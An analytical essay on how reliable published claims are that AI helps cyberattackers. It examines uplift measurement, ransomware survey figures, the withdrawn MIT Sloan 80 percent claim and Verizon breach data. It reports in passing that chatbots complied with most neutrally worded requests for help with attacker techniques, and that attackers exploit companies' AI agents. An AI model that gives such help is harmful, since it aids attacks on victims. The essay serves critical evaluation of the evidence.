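# How Reliable Is the Public Evidence That AI Is Helping Real-World Attackers?

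## What would show that AI is helping attackers

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system without permission, usually to steal data, extort money or cause damage. Most attacks follow a sequence of steps called the attack chain. The attacker picks a target, gets in (for example, with a stolen password or through a software flaw), moves around inside and then takes or breaks something. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do parts of this work, such as writing plausible emails, answering technical questions and producing code. When they are connected to tools and run as AI agents, they can carry out many steps with little human direction. Security companies, AI developers, governments and academic researchers have all published figures on how much this helps attackers. Some also publish similar figures on biological weapons, where there are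 almost no real attacks to count.

Uplift is the difference that AI makes to what an attacker achieves. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the extra ability to cause harm that a model gives someone beyond what conventional tools already allow. The baseline is therefore the same person using search engines, manuals and ordinary hacking software. Nobody can directly observe what that person would have managed without AI, known as the counterfactual, because an attacker who used a chatbot did not also run the same attack without one. Researchers have to estimate it, ideally from a comparison group.

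Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. If novices finish 10 percent of a set of tasks unaided and 30 percent with a model, the ratio is 3. It is also 3 if they go from 1 percent to 3 percent, so the ratio means little without the unaided rate. If they finish none of the tasks unaided but some with the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning flag because people can now do something they couldn't do before.

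Not everyone uses "uplift" this way, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, use it for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK government's AI institute links it to harmful tasks and bad actors. The developer Anthropic has a similar focus but gives no method for measuring uplift. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has used the term for improvement between model versions, which involves no human attacker.

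### Attempts, success rates and losses

Two lines of arithmetic keep most of the claims apart:

successful attacks = attempts × success rate

harm = successful attacks × average loss per success

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected yearly harm in the same way for each type of attack, and measures AI's contribution as the difference from a baseline without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) also splits attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes in a year.

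If attackers make 1,000 attempts in a year and 2 percent work, 20 attacks succeed. If AI triples the attempts to 3,000 while the success rate falls to 1.5 percent, 45 succeed. Harm rises to 2.25 times its old level if the average loss per successful attack stays the same. Someone looking only at the success rate would miss that increase and see only that the average attempt had become less effective. With 3,000 attempts, the success rate would have to drop below about 0.67 percent for the number of successes to fall below 20.

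The success rate may fall even if AI is helping, because AI could draw in low-skilled people who succeed less often than the existing attackers. With the same invented numbers, suppose the original attackers still make 1,000 attempts and now succeed 2.5 percent of the time, up from 2 percent. Newcomers who could not have attacked at all without AI make the other 2,000 attempts and succeed 1 percent of the time. The two groups have 25 and 20 successes, which is again 45 out of 3,000, or 1.5 percent. The overall success rate has fallen even though everyone in the example has become more capable. A falling rate is therefore poor evidence that AI isn't helping.

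When every step of an attack has to work, Anterola and colleagues calculate its success rate by multiplying the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. An attack with five steps that each have a 50 percent chance works about 3 percent of the time. If AI made one of those steps certain to succeed, the rate would double to about 6 percent. If that step already worked 95 percent of the time, making it certain would change the rate by almost nothing. Getting in is a partial exception, since an attacker who can try either a deceptive email or a software flaw needs only one of them to work. For most of the attack, though, AI's effect on the success rate depends heavily on whether it helps with the step that was holding attackers back.

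### Five claims that sound alike

Headlines about "AI-powered attacks" can refer to any of the following.

| Claim | What has changed | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI | Their tools | Whether they achieve anything extra |
| They work faster | Hours per attack | Whether they spend the saved time on more attacks |
| They attack more | Attempts | Whether the extra attempts work |
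| They succeed more often | Success rate | Whether total successes rose |
| They do more damage | Loss per success, or total harm | Whether AI was the cause |

The mistake is usually to treat evidence for the top row as evidence for one of the lower ones. For example, a widely repeated claim that AI was behind about 80 percent of ransomware attacks (in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment) has since been withdrawn, but even if it had held up, it would only have shown that attackers were using AI. AI use and better results can also occur together for reasons other than AI helping, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes of organisations in general. The gangs that adopt AI first may be the ones that were already well run.

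Some researchers have separate names for these effects. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes "capability uplift", meaning better skills and more people able to mount sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", meaning greater scale and speed. Murray and colleagues distinguish between the chance of success, the volume of attacks and the ability to go after larger, better defended victims. They modelled nine kinds of attack and found higher total risk with AI in seven, with no single factor driving the rise. Their inputs were estimates by human experts and by language models playing experts, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The nine human experts in their study disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage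 than about the chance of success.

### Four kinds of evidence

Surveys come closest to a fair sample of victims. The best public example is probably the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its interviewers contacted a random sample of businesses and heard from 2,112 of them between August and December 2025. Random sampling guards against selection bias, which occurs when the cases a researcher sees differ systematically from those the researcher doesn't see. The survey found that 43 percent of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, the same as the year before and down from 50 percent the year before that. Yet people in the follow-up interviews thought attack volumes were rising.

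Attempted attacks could increase a lot without changing the 43 percent figure, because it is a share of businesses, and a firm that noticed one attack counts the same as a firm that noticed fifty. The margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points either way, so a small change would not show up. Respondents can also report only the attacks they noticed. DSIT adds that badly hit firms may be less willing to take part, though it has no direct evidence of this.

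Incident counts come from police complaints, the case files of firms that clean up after break-ins, and the telemetry that security companies collect from their customers' machines. They hold more technical detail than surveys, but they cover only victims who reported an incident and customers of these companies. Among UK businesses that had noticed a breach, DSIT found that 62 percent kept an internal record and 40 percent reported their most disruptive breach to anyone outside the company. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) compared 27 earlier estimates and arrived at a worldwide total of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI added 20 percent to that total, or $100 billion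 a year, the new figure would still be well within the interval. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to detect such an increase directly, and warn that security vendors have a commercial reason to publish large numbers.

AI developers can see what attackers type into their models, which victims cannot. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued. Such a collection is good evidence for the first of the five claims, but it doesn't show what share of all attacks involve AI. A developer rarely learns whether the attack went ahead, whether it worked, or whether the attacker would have managed without AI. It also sees only its own customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that attackers can run open-weight models, which anyone can download, offline,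 where no developer can see how they are used.

Of the four, only controlled experiments are designed to show what would have happened without AI. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition, in which the model works alone, to show whether the human contributes anything. These experiments can measure how much AI improves people's skill or speed on a task, but not how many people will choose to attack, so they cannot be used to estimate the "attempts" term.

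These trials also have practical problems. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies, on subjects from biology to office work. Developers update models during a trial, participants in the control group use AI on the side, and the ordinary tools used as the baseline keep changing. The median study had 110 participants, and researchers mostly recruited whoever they could reach. Participants in cyber experiments are generally not criminals.

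### What victims never see

A company that has been broken into is usually poorly placed to say whether AI was involved. Vectra AI's *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, a blog post by a firm that sells detection products, describes most current attacker use of AI as preparation on machines the victim does not own. If an attacker uses a model to write malicious code on their own laptop, the victim's logs hold no record of it. The victim sees only the result, such as an email, a file or a login with a valid password, and either a model or a criminal who writes well could have produced a fluent email.

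Failed attacks leave even less evidence. If a filter deletes a message, nobody reads it or reports it. Official definitions can also exclude failures. In its estimates of cyber crime, as opposed to breaches and attacks in general, DSIT aims to exclude attacks that software stopped. That is sensible for counting crimes, but it omits many of the attempts needed to calculate a success rate.

An investigator who sees only the successes in the invented example, which rise from 20 to 45, cannot tell whether attackers made more attempts or became more effective. The cause could be 3,000 attempts with a 1.5 percent success rate. It could equally be the original 1,000 attempts with a 4.5 percent success rate, which would mean much more effective attackers and no increase in volume.

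Better detection can increase the number of recorded attacks even when the number of actual attacks stays the same. If victims notice 40 percent of 20 successful attacks, they record 8. If they buy better tools and notice 90 percent, they record 18. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives improved detection as a possible explanation for observed increases in attack frequency. In February 2026, it assessed that AI was contributing to the speed and scale of attacks, but that its effect on their frequency was unknown.

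### Why a test score is not uplift

With so little to observe in the field, developers and academics test the models instead. They give them capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking tasks that end with the retrieval of a hidden piece of text, and publish the share solved. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that these scores don't support the conclusions people draw from them. In other fields, risk assessors ask what could go wrong, how often it will, and how bad it would be. A capability test identifies something that could go wrong but only partly shows how often it will. Whether attackers adopt the tool depends on other things, such as whether it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, is easy to use and gets past defences.

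Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 requests for help with techniques from ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attacker methods kept by the nonprofit MITRE, and gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They worded the requests neutrally, as a working programmer might. The models complied with 90 to 99 percent of them. GPT-4's answers were correct 52 percent of the time, Claude's 55 percent and Gemini's 33 percent. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated this kind of misuse only a moderate risk, because the models helped people who already had some knowledge use known techniques faster, but did not make new kinds of attack possible or turn complete novices into attackers.

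Lukošiūtė and Swanda's best evidence from outside the laboratory is about phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Language models could write these messages by the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a nonprofit that tracks such attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. If losing free addresses hurt phishers that much, writing the emails was probably never the hard part. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may instead have been slow to adopt the new tools.

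The "moderate" verdict is weak evidence about current models because the models it covered are long superseded. It was also a judgement that wasn't based on any measurement of attackers. The FBI figures depend on victims reporting crimes, which is a common weakness of such counts. Lukošiūtė and Swanda address the objection that broad testing is worth doing as an early warning because nobody can predict which capabilities will turn dangerous. They reply that researchers still have to choose where to focus their effort.

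A model's success rate on a set of tasks does not show how much it helps attackers, whether the model is old or new. A model that solves 90 percent of the tasks would provide almost no uplift if attackers already complete them with free software, while one that solves 20 percent could matter a great deal if its users could not otherwise complete any. To tell these cases apart, someone has to give the same tasks to people without the model.

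## Claims that AI is behind most ransomware

In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83 percent of recorded ransomware attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", a claim that has since been withdrawn. Michael Siegel and Sander Zeijlemaker worked on cybersecurity at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and their two co-authors worked at Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk. The paper's subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", goes further than the figure, because a gang can use a chatbot to translate its emails without AI driving its attacks. In September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025), an article on the news site SecureWorld, said that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic came from comprehensive real-world data.

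### How the paper reached 80.83 percent

Siegel and colleagues labelled eight gangs as AI users, added up all the attacks by those gangs, and divided by a total of 2,811 attacks. Their tables contain enough data to repeat the calculation.

| Gang | Attacks in 2023 | Attacks in 2024 | In the "AI" total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 1,151 | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 117 | 548 | Yes |
| Akira | 250 | 314 | Yes |
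| BlackBasta | 223 | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 346 | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 102 | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 39 | 84 | Yes |
| FunkSec | 34 | 74 | Yes |
| Play | 344 | 340 | No |
| Medusa | 145 | 199 | No |
| **All ten gangs** | 2,751 | 2,811 | |
| **The eight "AI" gangs** | 2,262 | 2,272 | |
| **Share** | 82.2% | 80.8% | |

The eight gangs' attacks in 2024 total 2,272, which is 80.83 percent of 2,811. This total counts every attack by those gangs as an AI attack. If AI had played a part in only a tenth of them, the true share would have been about 8 percent, but this method would still have produced 80.83 percent.

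The denominator is wrong too. Siegel and colleagues describe 2,811 as the total number of ransomware events recorded in 2023 and 2024, but it exactly matches the number of attacks by these ten gangs in 2024 alone, so attacks by every other gang are missing. They also list all ten gangs, including Play and Medusa, under the heading "AI associated", which would make the AI share 100 percent. Elsewhere, they write that the ten gangs account for almost 80 percent of all ransomware attacks, which can't be true if the total contains only those ten.

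With this method, the AI share changes whenever a gang grows or shrinks, even if no one changes tools. If police had stopped all LockBit attacks in 2024, the share would have dropped to 73 percent. The method gives 82.2 percent for 2023, so on the paper's own numbers the AI share fell slightly in a period when Siegel and colleagues describe criminals as rapidly adopting AI.

### The evidence for the labels

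The claim therefore depends on whether the eight gangs deserve the label, and Siegel and colleagues give one footnote per gang as evidence. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, which carried out 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, the footnotes cite advisories from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). These are guides for defenders that describe how a gang breaks in, which tools it runs and how to stop it. Siegel and colleagues quote no finding about AI from any of them. CISA first published the LockBit advisory in June 2023, so it could hardly have recorded how LockBit carried out its 815 attacks in 2024.

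The LockBit advisory also gives a good reason not to label a whole gang. LockBit supplies the ransomware, and outside partners called affiliates carry out the attacks. In *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors LockBit*, CISA and its partners warn that methods vary significantly because the affiliates are numerous and unconnected. One affiliate's use of a chatbot is therefore weak evidence about the rest.

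The footnotes for three of the other four gangs are no better. For Akira (314 attacks), Siegel and colleagues cite a web page titled with a warning from experts that the gang is "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a forecast about the following year. For Cactus they cite a blog post by Darktrace, a security firm, about detecting and stopping an infection, and for DragonForce a page about an attack on a single company. For the fourth gang, FunkSec, they cite a report by the security firm Check Point about AI that the gang was already using. FunkSec made 74 of the 2,811 attacks, or 2.6 percent.

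Siegel and colleagues also never settle what counts as AI. They credit Emotet, an old family of malicious software, with "AI-like features" because it guesses passwords and looks for badly configured machines. They describe WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread in 2017, as AI-powered. They count Clop because it targets valuable files and skips the rest. Ordinary code can do all of this. If any automation counts as AI, then most ransomware has always been "AI-powered," and the claim doesn't show that anything has changed.

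The same paper has a similar problem with a phishing statistic. Siegel and colleagues write that AI-generated phishing emails have increased by over 1,000 percent since 2022. They cite a press release from SlashNext, an email security company, whose title announces a 1,265 percent increase in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT. That figure covers phishing emails of every kind and doesn't show how many were written with AI.

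### Criticism and withdrawal

Security researchers harshly criticized the paper in autumn 2025. Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major gang as using AI, and added, "it's also not true, I monitor many of them". He also noted that Emotet had not existed for years. Marcus Hutchins said he laughed at the title and laughed harder at the methodology. Outsiders can't check Beaumont's observations of the gangs, but the problems with the paper's arithmetic and footnotes don't depend on them.

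MIT Sloan took the paper off its website and posted a note saying it was being updated after recent reviews. Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. The second point undermines the paper's figure of 80.83 percent, which can't have been a measurement if researchers still had to find a way to measure AI use.

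Techzine, a technology news site, reported that MIT Sloan had also given the blog post publicising the study a more neutral title. It relayed an alleged conflict of interest as well: two MIT professors sit on the board of Safe Security, which funds the collaboration. The paper openly lists two of the company's employees on its title page, but it also advises defenders to use automated AI tools for quantifying risk, with a footnote to Safe Security's website. These ties do not prove that anyone distorted the figure, but they made a clear method especially important, and the paper's method was unusually poor.

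### The 84 percent figure

A similar number appeared in the news a year later. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) presents the figure as a share of attacks in its headline, but as a share of surveyed victims in its first sentence. The survey came from Semperis, a company that protects identity systems, the software that controls who can log in to what. Semperis (2026) announced the results in October under a headline about increases in AI-driven attacks. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the respondents were 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

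The share of victims reporting AI involvement can be very different from the share of attacks involving AI, because 69 percent of these organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. If 100 victims had three attacks each, and 84 of them answered yes because AI played a part in one of the three, AI would have been involved in 84 of 300 attacks, or 28 percent. CBS isn't solely to blame for the confusion, since Semperis itself writes on the summary page for its *Ransomware Risk Report* that 84 percent "of attacks weaponized AI in some way".

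The phrase "in some way" is broad. The same page gives two narrower results: 40 percent of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack, and 44 percent said that attackers had exploited their own AI agents or systems. Semperis doesn't explain the headline figure of 84 percent, but it may be the sum of these two answers. If so, well under half of the victims thought that the attackers had used any AI of their own. A criminal who gets into a company through its badly secured AI assistant has found a new weak point, which may well be a serious problem, but this doesn't mean that AI has made the criminal more capable.

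The summary page does not give the wording of the AI question or explain how Semperis found its respondents. For the previous edition, the *2025 Ransomware Risk Report* (2025), Semperis worked with the research firm Censuswide and covered ten countries and eight sectors.

### The 65 percent figure

Proofpoint (2026), a company best known for email security, surveyed 953 full-time security professionals in 12 countries during March and April and published the results in July. Among organisations that had experienced a ransomware attack, 65 percent said that AI had made the attack more effective (28 percent significantly and 37 percent somewhat). Only 9 percent reported no evidence of AI use. The remaining 26 percent presumably saw signs of AI but no benefit to the attacker, or did not know.

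Proofpoint's announcement omits the question wording, how people were recruited, and how many of the 953 had been victims, which is the denominator of the 65 percent. Proofpoint also describes the same opinions in increasingly firm terms. In the announcement, victims "said" that AI had made the attack more effective. On the download page for Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), they "confirmed" it. The full report, as quoted in Palmer's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026), calls evidence of AI involvement "the norm, not the exception".

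Proofpoint's main explanation is that AI helps criminals write convincing messages and steal passwords. But only 34 percent of incidents began with phishing or other email deception. If each respondent described one incident, at least 31 percent of victims credited AI with improving an attack that began some other way. Palmer reports that when explaining why their defences failed, 40 percent of respondents said the lure looked legitimate enough that the employee suspected nothing. A third said their email security missed the attack entirely, and a quarter blamed gaps or misconfigured controls. People fell for convincing emails long before language models existed, and misconfigured controls let in attackers whether or not they use AI.

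The results also vary a lot between countries. In the United States, 81 percent of victims said that AI had made the attack more effective. In Singapore, the figure was 68 percent in the text of Proofpoint's local announcement and 65 percent in its headline. Only 10 percent there chose "significantly". Proofpoint suggests that American organisations face more sophisticated impersonation, but the samples are too small to draw firm conclusions about the differences. An average of 79 people per country took part, and fewer were victims. Even a random sample of 79 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. People in different countries may also differ in how readily they choose the strongest answer.

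### Who answers these surveys

Both companies appear to have reached an unusual set of organisations. According to クラウド Watch's *日本企業の7割がランサムウェア感染の経験あり、支払っても約4割が追加要求に直面* (2026), a Japanese report on the Proofpoint survey, 70 percent of the Japanese firms surveyed had experienced a ransomware infection. In the UK government's random sample, 43 percent of businesses had noticed a breach or attack of any kind in the past year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the countries, the periods and probably the sizes of the firms differ, but 70 percent for ransomware alone is very high for a cross-section of companies.

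Ransom payments offer another check on the surveys. In the Semperis survey 59 percent of victims had paid, and in the Proofpoint survey 54 percent had, rising to 93 percent in the United States. IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* reports a rate of 24 percent among ransomware victims, from a study by the consultancies S-RM and FGS Global of more than 800 incidents that responders handled in 2025. Those cases are a selected group too, because victims that hire professional responders may get help restoring their systems and may have less need to pay. An organisation attacked several times in a year also has several chances to pay. Even so, the gap is wide enough to raise doubts about whether the survey respondents represent ransomware victims in general.

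Companies often recruit for such surveys through commercial panels. Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, is more open than most about how this works. For a Halcyon survey that also covered AI, one research firm prepared an online questionnaire and another, Rep Data, distributed it to 100 security leaders in the United States. Panels reach people with a particular job quickly, but those people aren't a random sample of all companies or all victims, and recruiting more of them doesn't change that. Sophos (2026) surveyed 2,158 victims about the causes of their attacks. A sample of that size removes most of the random error but doesn't reduce any selection bias.

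### How a victim could know

The larger problem is with the answers themselves, because attackers mostly use AI out of the victim's sight, as the previous section explained. But if criminals exploited a company's own AI agent, its logs may record what they asked the agent to do. Malicious software that contacts a language model while it runs can also leave traces of the connection. Investigators sometimes find code with tidy explanatory comments on every part, which chatbots write by default and human criminals rarely do. Such comments only suggest AI use, since some programmers do write careful comments, and their absence doesn't rule it out, since anyone can delete them.

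Most victims will have no evidence like this when they answer a survey question about whether attackers used AI. Some will say yes because they have read that most ransomware now uses it. Blaming AI is also more comfortable than blaming a missing software update, particularly for the people responsible for keeping the attackers out.

A small amount of arithmetic shows how much this can distort a result:

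reported share = (true share × how often victims say "AI" when it was used) + (share without AI × how often victims say "AI" when it was not)

Suppose that attackers used AI in 20 percent of attacks, and that victims blamed AI in 90 percent of those attacks and 80 percent of the rest. The survey would find that 82 percent of victims blamed AI (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.82), but 64 of every 82 who did so would be wrong. If AI use then doubled to 40 percent of attacks, the survey result would rise only to 84 percent. If attackers stopped using AI, it would still be 80 percent.

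The survey result depends heavily on how often victims blame AI for attacks that didn't use it. If they did so in only 10 percent of those attacks, the same 20 percent of real AI use would give a survey result of 26 percent. Neither Semperis nor Proofpoint estimates how often its respondents are wrong, so nobody can work out the real share from the 84 percent figure. Researchers could get a rough estimate of the error rate by showing security staff a mix of case files, including some from before ChatGPT existed, and counting how many of the old attacks the staff attribute to AI.

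False alarms also make trends hard to interpret. If news coverage persuades more victims to suspect AI, the reported share will rise even if attackers change nothing. The widely repeated claim that AI is behind 80 percent of ransomware could have had this effect on later surveys, although nobody has tested whether it did.

Surveys can also understate AI use. If attackers used AI in 80 percent of attacks and victims noticed it in 30 percent of those, with no false alarms, the survey figure would be 24 percent. So the real share in 2026 could be below 84 percent or above it. It would not be surprising if most criminals used AI, since they have the same reasons as everyone else to use a cheap tool that writes text and code, but the surveys are not good evidence that they do.

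Proofpoint's question about effectiveness is harder still, because respondents have to judge how the same attack would have gone without AI. Everyone who answered it had also suffered a successful attack. If 100 of 1,000 attempted attacks succeed, 65 of them with AI, the success rates depend on how many attempts used AI. If 650 did, the success rate is 10 percent with or without AI, so AI makes no difference. If 400 did, the rates are about 16 percent with AI and 6 percent without, and AI looks very useful. If 800 did, the rates are about 8 percent with AI and 17.5 percent without. A survey of victims would look the same in all three cases because it leaves out the 900 failed attempts.

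### Older lessons about cybercrime surveys

Researchers criticized surveys of this kind well before anyone asked about AI. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research examined estimates of how much money people lose to cybercrime. The title refers to sex surveys in which men report more female partners on average than women report male partners. In a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, the two averages must match. A few men who wildly exaggerate can account for much of the difference.

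The same is true of cybercrime losses, because most people lose nothing and a few lose a lot. Florêncio and Herley give the example of a survey of 1,000 people in which one person claims to have lost $50,000. Scaled up to a population of 200 million, that answer adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Nobody checks the claim, and no one can report a negative loss to offset it, so errors and exaggerations mostly push the total up. Florêncio and Herley found that in many surveys, one or two answers accounted for most of the estimate.

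This problem is much smaller for the 84 and 65 percent figures, because each respondent counts only once, but it is serious for the average costs that often appear beside such figures. CrowdStrike's *Ransomware Reality* puts the average cost of downtime at $1.7 million per incident. In a hypothetical survey where 99 victims lose $200,000 each and one reports losing $150 million, the average is also about $1.7 million, and the one large answer makes up 88 percent of the total. If that respondent typed an extra zero and really lost $15 million, the true average is about $350,000. Without the median or the spread of answers, a reader can't tell whether an average reflects a typical victim's loss or one mistaken answer.

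The general point about rare events does carry over to the AI figures. When few people in a sample have had some experience, wrong answers from even a modest share of the others can outnumber the right ones, as with the 64 mistaken victims in the misclassification example.

*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), by Ross Anderson and colleagues, examines each category of cybercrime and separates what criminals take from indirect losses and from what society spends on defence. The UK Ministry of Defence requested the study, at a time when many people suspected that earlier estimates had exaggerated the problem. One network of hijacked computers sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners an estimated $2.7 million, while spending on spam prevention probably exceeded a billion dollars. A statement that AI "increased the cost of cybercrime" could therefore mean that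 criminals took more, or that frightened companies bought more security software.

### What the sponsors sell

Anderson and colleagues also warned that errors in cybercrime statistics can be deliberate, because security companies and government agencies benefit from exaggerating threats. The sponsors of the recent surveys have an obvious interest in the results. Semperis, which protects identity systems, reports in its summary that 87 percent of attacks targeted them. Proofpoint, which sells email security, concludes that ransomware is mainly a problem of people and trusted communications. CrowdStrike ends the account of its ransomware survey by saying that the future belongs to whoever "holds the AI advantage" and then recommending its own AI product.

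A company that believes logins are the weak point of most networks will build a product to protect them and also ask about them in surveys, and it could be right. Security companies employ many of the people who know the most about ransomware, and few others would pay to question a thousand victims. But commercial pressure can distort the evidence without anyone inventing data. It affects which questions go into the survey and which result becomes the headline, and it leaves little reason to run a follow-up that might make the number smaller. For example, "84% of attacks weaponized AI in some way" is a better advertisement than "40 percent of victims believe that they suffered an AI-based attack", although both appear on the same page.

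Sponsors could answer much of this criticism by publishing the full questionnaire, the number of people behind each percentage and the "don't know" answers. Publishing these details would not give competitors or criminals any useful information.

### The best case for the surveys

The security staff who answer these surveys see the emails, the malicious files and often an outside investigator's report, so their guesses are better informed than the public's. An anonymous questionnaire can also cover the many incidents that victims never disclose outside the company.

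Some survey answers require much less guesswork than others. In the Semperis survey, 44 percent of respondents said that attackers had exploited their organizations' AI systems. They could in principle check this, because it happened on equipment they control. They may still be wrong, or may have stretched the meaning of "exploited", but this is probably the AI result in these surveys most worth following up.

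Changes over time can also be informative if a company keeps its questions and recruitment the same, because a sample with too many payers every year could still show a real decline. The share of Semperis's respondents who paid a ransom fell from 78 percent in 2024 to 69 percent in 2025 and 59 percent in 2026. Semperis expanded its survey in 2025, though, so part of the change may come from asking different people. In S-RM's figures, the share of victims who paid rose from 14 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2025, which is a reason not to rely on either trend.

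Two companies got high figures independently, but that doesn't rule out a shared error. If respondents to both surveys tend to blame AI when they don't know whether attackers used it, both figures will be too high.

### Documented cases

Individual investigations give firmer evidence that ransomware criminals use AI, but they cover very few attacks. Check Point's researchers, for example, described FunkSec, a gang that appeared in late 2024 and quickly claimed dozens of victims. They judged from its tools and code that its members were inexperienced and had probably used AI to help write their software. If they are right, FunkSec comes close to the newcomers in the previous section's example, who could not have attacked in this way without AI. But the researchers also found that some of the data FunkSec claimed to have stolen came from older leaks, so its own list of victims is a doubtful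 measure of what it achieved. The table in the MIT Sloan paper lists 34 attacks by FunkSec in 2023, the year before Check Point says the gang emerged.

Investigators can get a case wrong even when they have the software to examine. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program used a freely downloadable language model to write parts of its malicious code as it ran. ESET was right that the program used AI, but researchers at New York University had built it as an academic prototype, and ESET had not seen anyone use it against a real victim.

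## What breach statistics say about AI

Single cases like FunkSec and PromptLock can't show a trend, so people looking for one usually turn to large collections of investigated break-ins. The best known is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, now in its 19th edition. Verizon is a US telecommunications company with its own security investigators, and almost a hundred other organisations send it data, including incident response firms, police forces and cyber insurers. Sophos, Proofpoint and Halcyon, which also run ransomware surveys, are contributors, as is the AI developer Anthropic.

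The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025. It contains 31,861 incidents, meaning events that compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Of these, 22,625 were breaches, in which someone is confirmed to have obtained data without authorisation.

The most quoted finding is about initial access. Attackers began 31 percent of breaches by exploiting a software flaw, up from 20 percent the year before. They began 13 percent with stolen credentials, such as passwords, down from 22 percent. Some details matter for reading these numbers:

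- The percentages leave out breaches caused by staff mistakes or insider misuse. The total is therefore about 20,000 breaches, and the 31 percent is roughly 6,200 of them.
- Verizon added a category this year for "pretexting", in which an attacker talks a victim into something, often by phone. It absorbed some cases that would have counted as stolen credentials. On the old definition the figure would have been 16 percent, so a third of the nine-point drop comes from the new category.
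- The ranking covers only the first known step. Counting credential abuse at any point in a breach, it is still on top at 39 percent.

Software flaws come out ahead as a first step on either definition. None of these figures has anything to do with AI.

### Whether Verizon measured AI use

Verizon sorts attackers' actions into seven categories, such as hacking, malware and social deception. Exploiting a flaw counts as hacking whether the attacker found the flaw with a language model, read about it on a forum or bought a finished tool. Verizon analyzes how breaches began, who carried them out and what the attackers did. That analysis doesn't count the breaches in which attackers used AI, so nobody can calculate the share of "AI-related" breaches from this data.

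The figures on attackers' use of AI come from a separate set of accounts that Anthropic had acted against for misusing its models. Verizon compares the two datasets only in aggregate, and writes in its methodology appendix that proving causes is best left to randomised trials.

The banned users wanted help with phishing more than with any other way of breaking in, but phishing began 16 percent of breaches in both years. Verizon suggests that AI may therefore not be making phishing more successful against organisations. That may be right, but phishing's share of breaches doesn't measure its success rate. If every method had produced twice as many breaches, phishing's share would still be 16 percent.

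Their overall judgement is that AI's main effect so far is "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", though they add that this could be out of date by the time anyone reads it. It is based on what banned users asked a chatbot to do, so it is evidence about how attackers use AI, not about how breaches happen. Even so, it differs greatly from the headlines that followed.

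A writer could honestly cite the same Verizon report for a more alarming view. In a guest appendix that contains no data, three US Secret Service staff write that AI agents can automate every stage of cybercrime and that unskilled criminals can launch sophisticated campaigns with a few queries.

### How the 31 percent became an AI statistic

The confusion about AI's role began with Verizon's own press release of 19 May, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which announced that nearly a third of breaches start with "vulnerability exploitation in an AI world". The phrase "in an AI world" adds no information, since it applies to every breach in 2025, whether or not AI was involved. The release also mentions that "AI-detected vulnerabilities are in the news" in the same sentence that announces software flaws overtaking stolen credentials.

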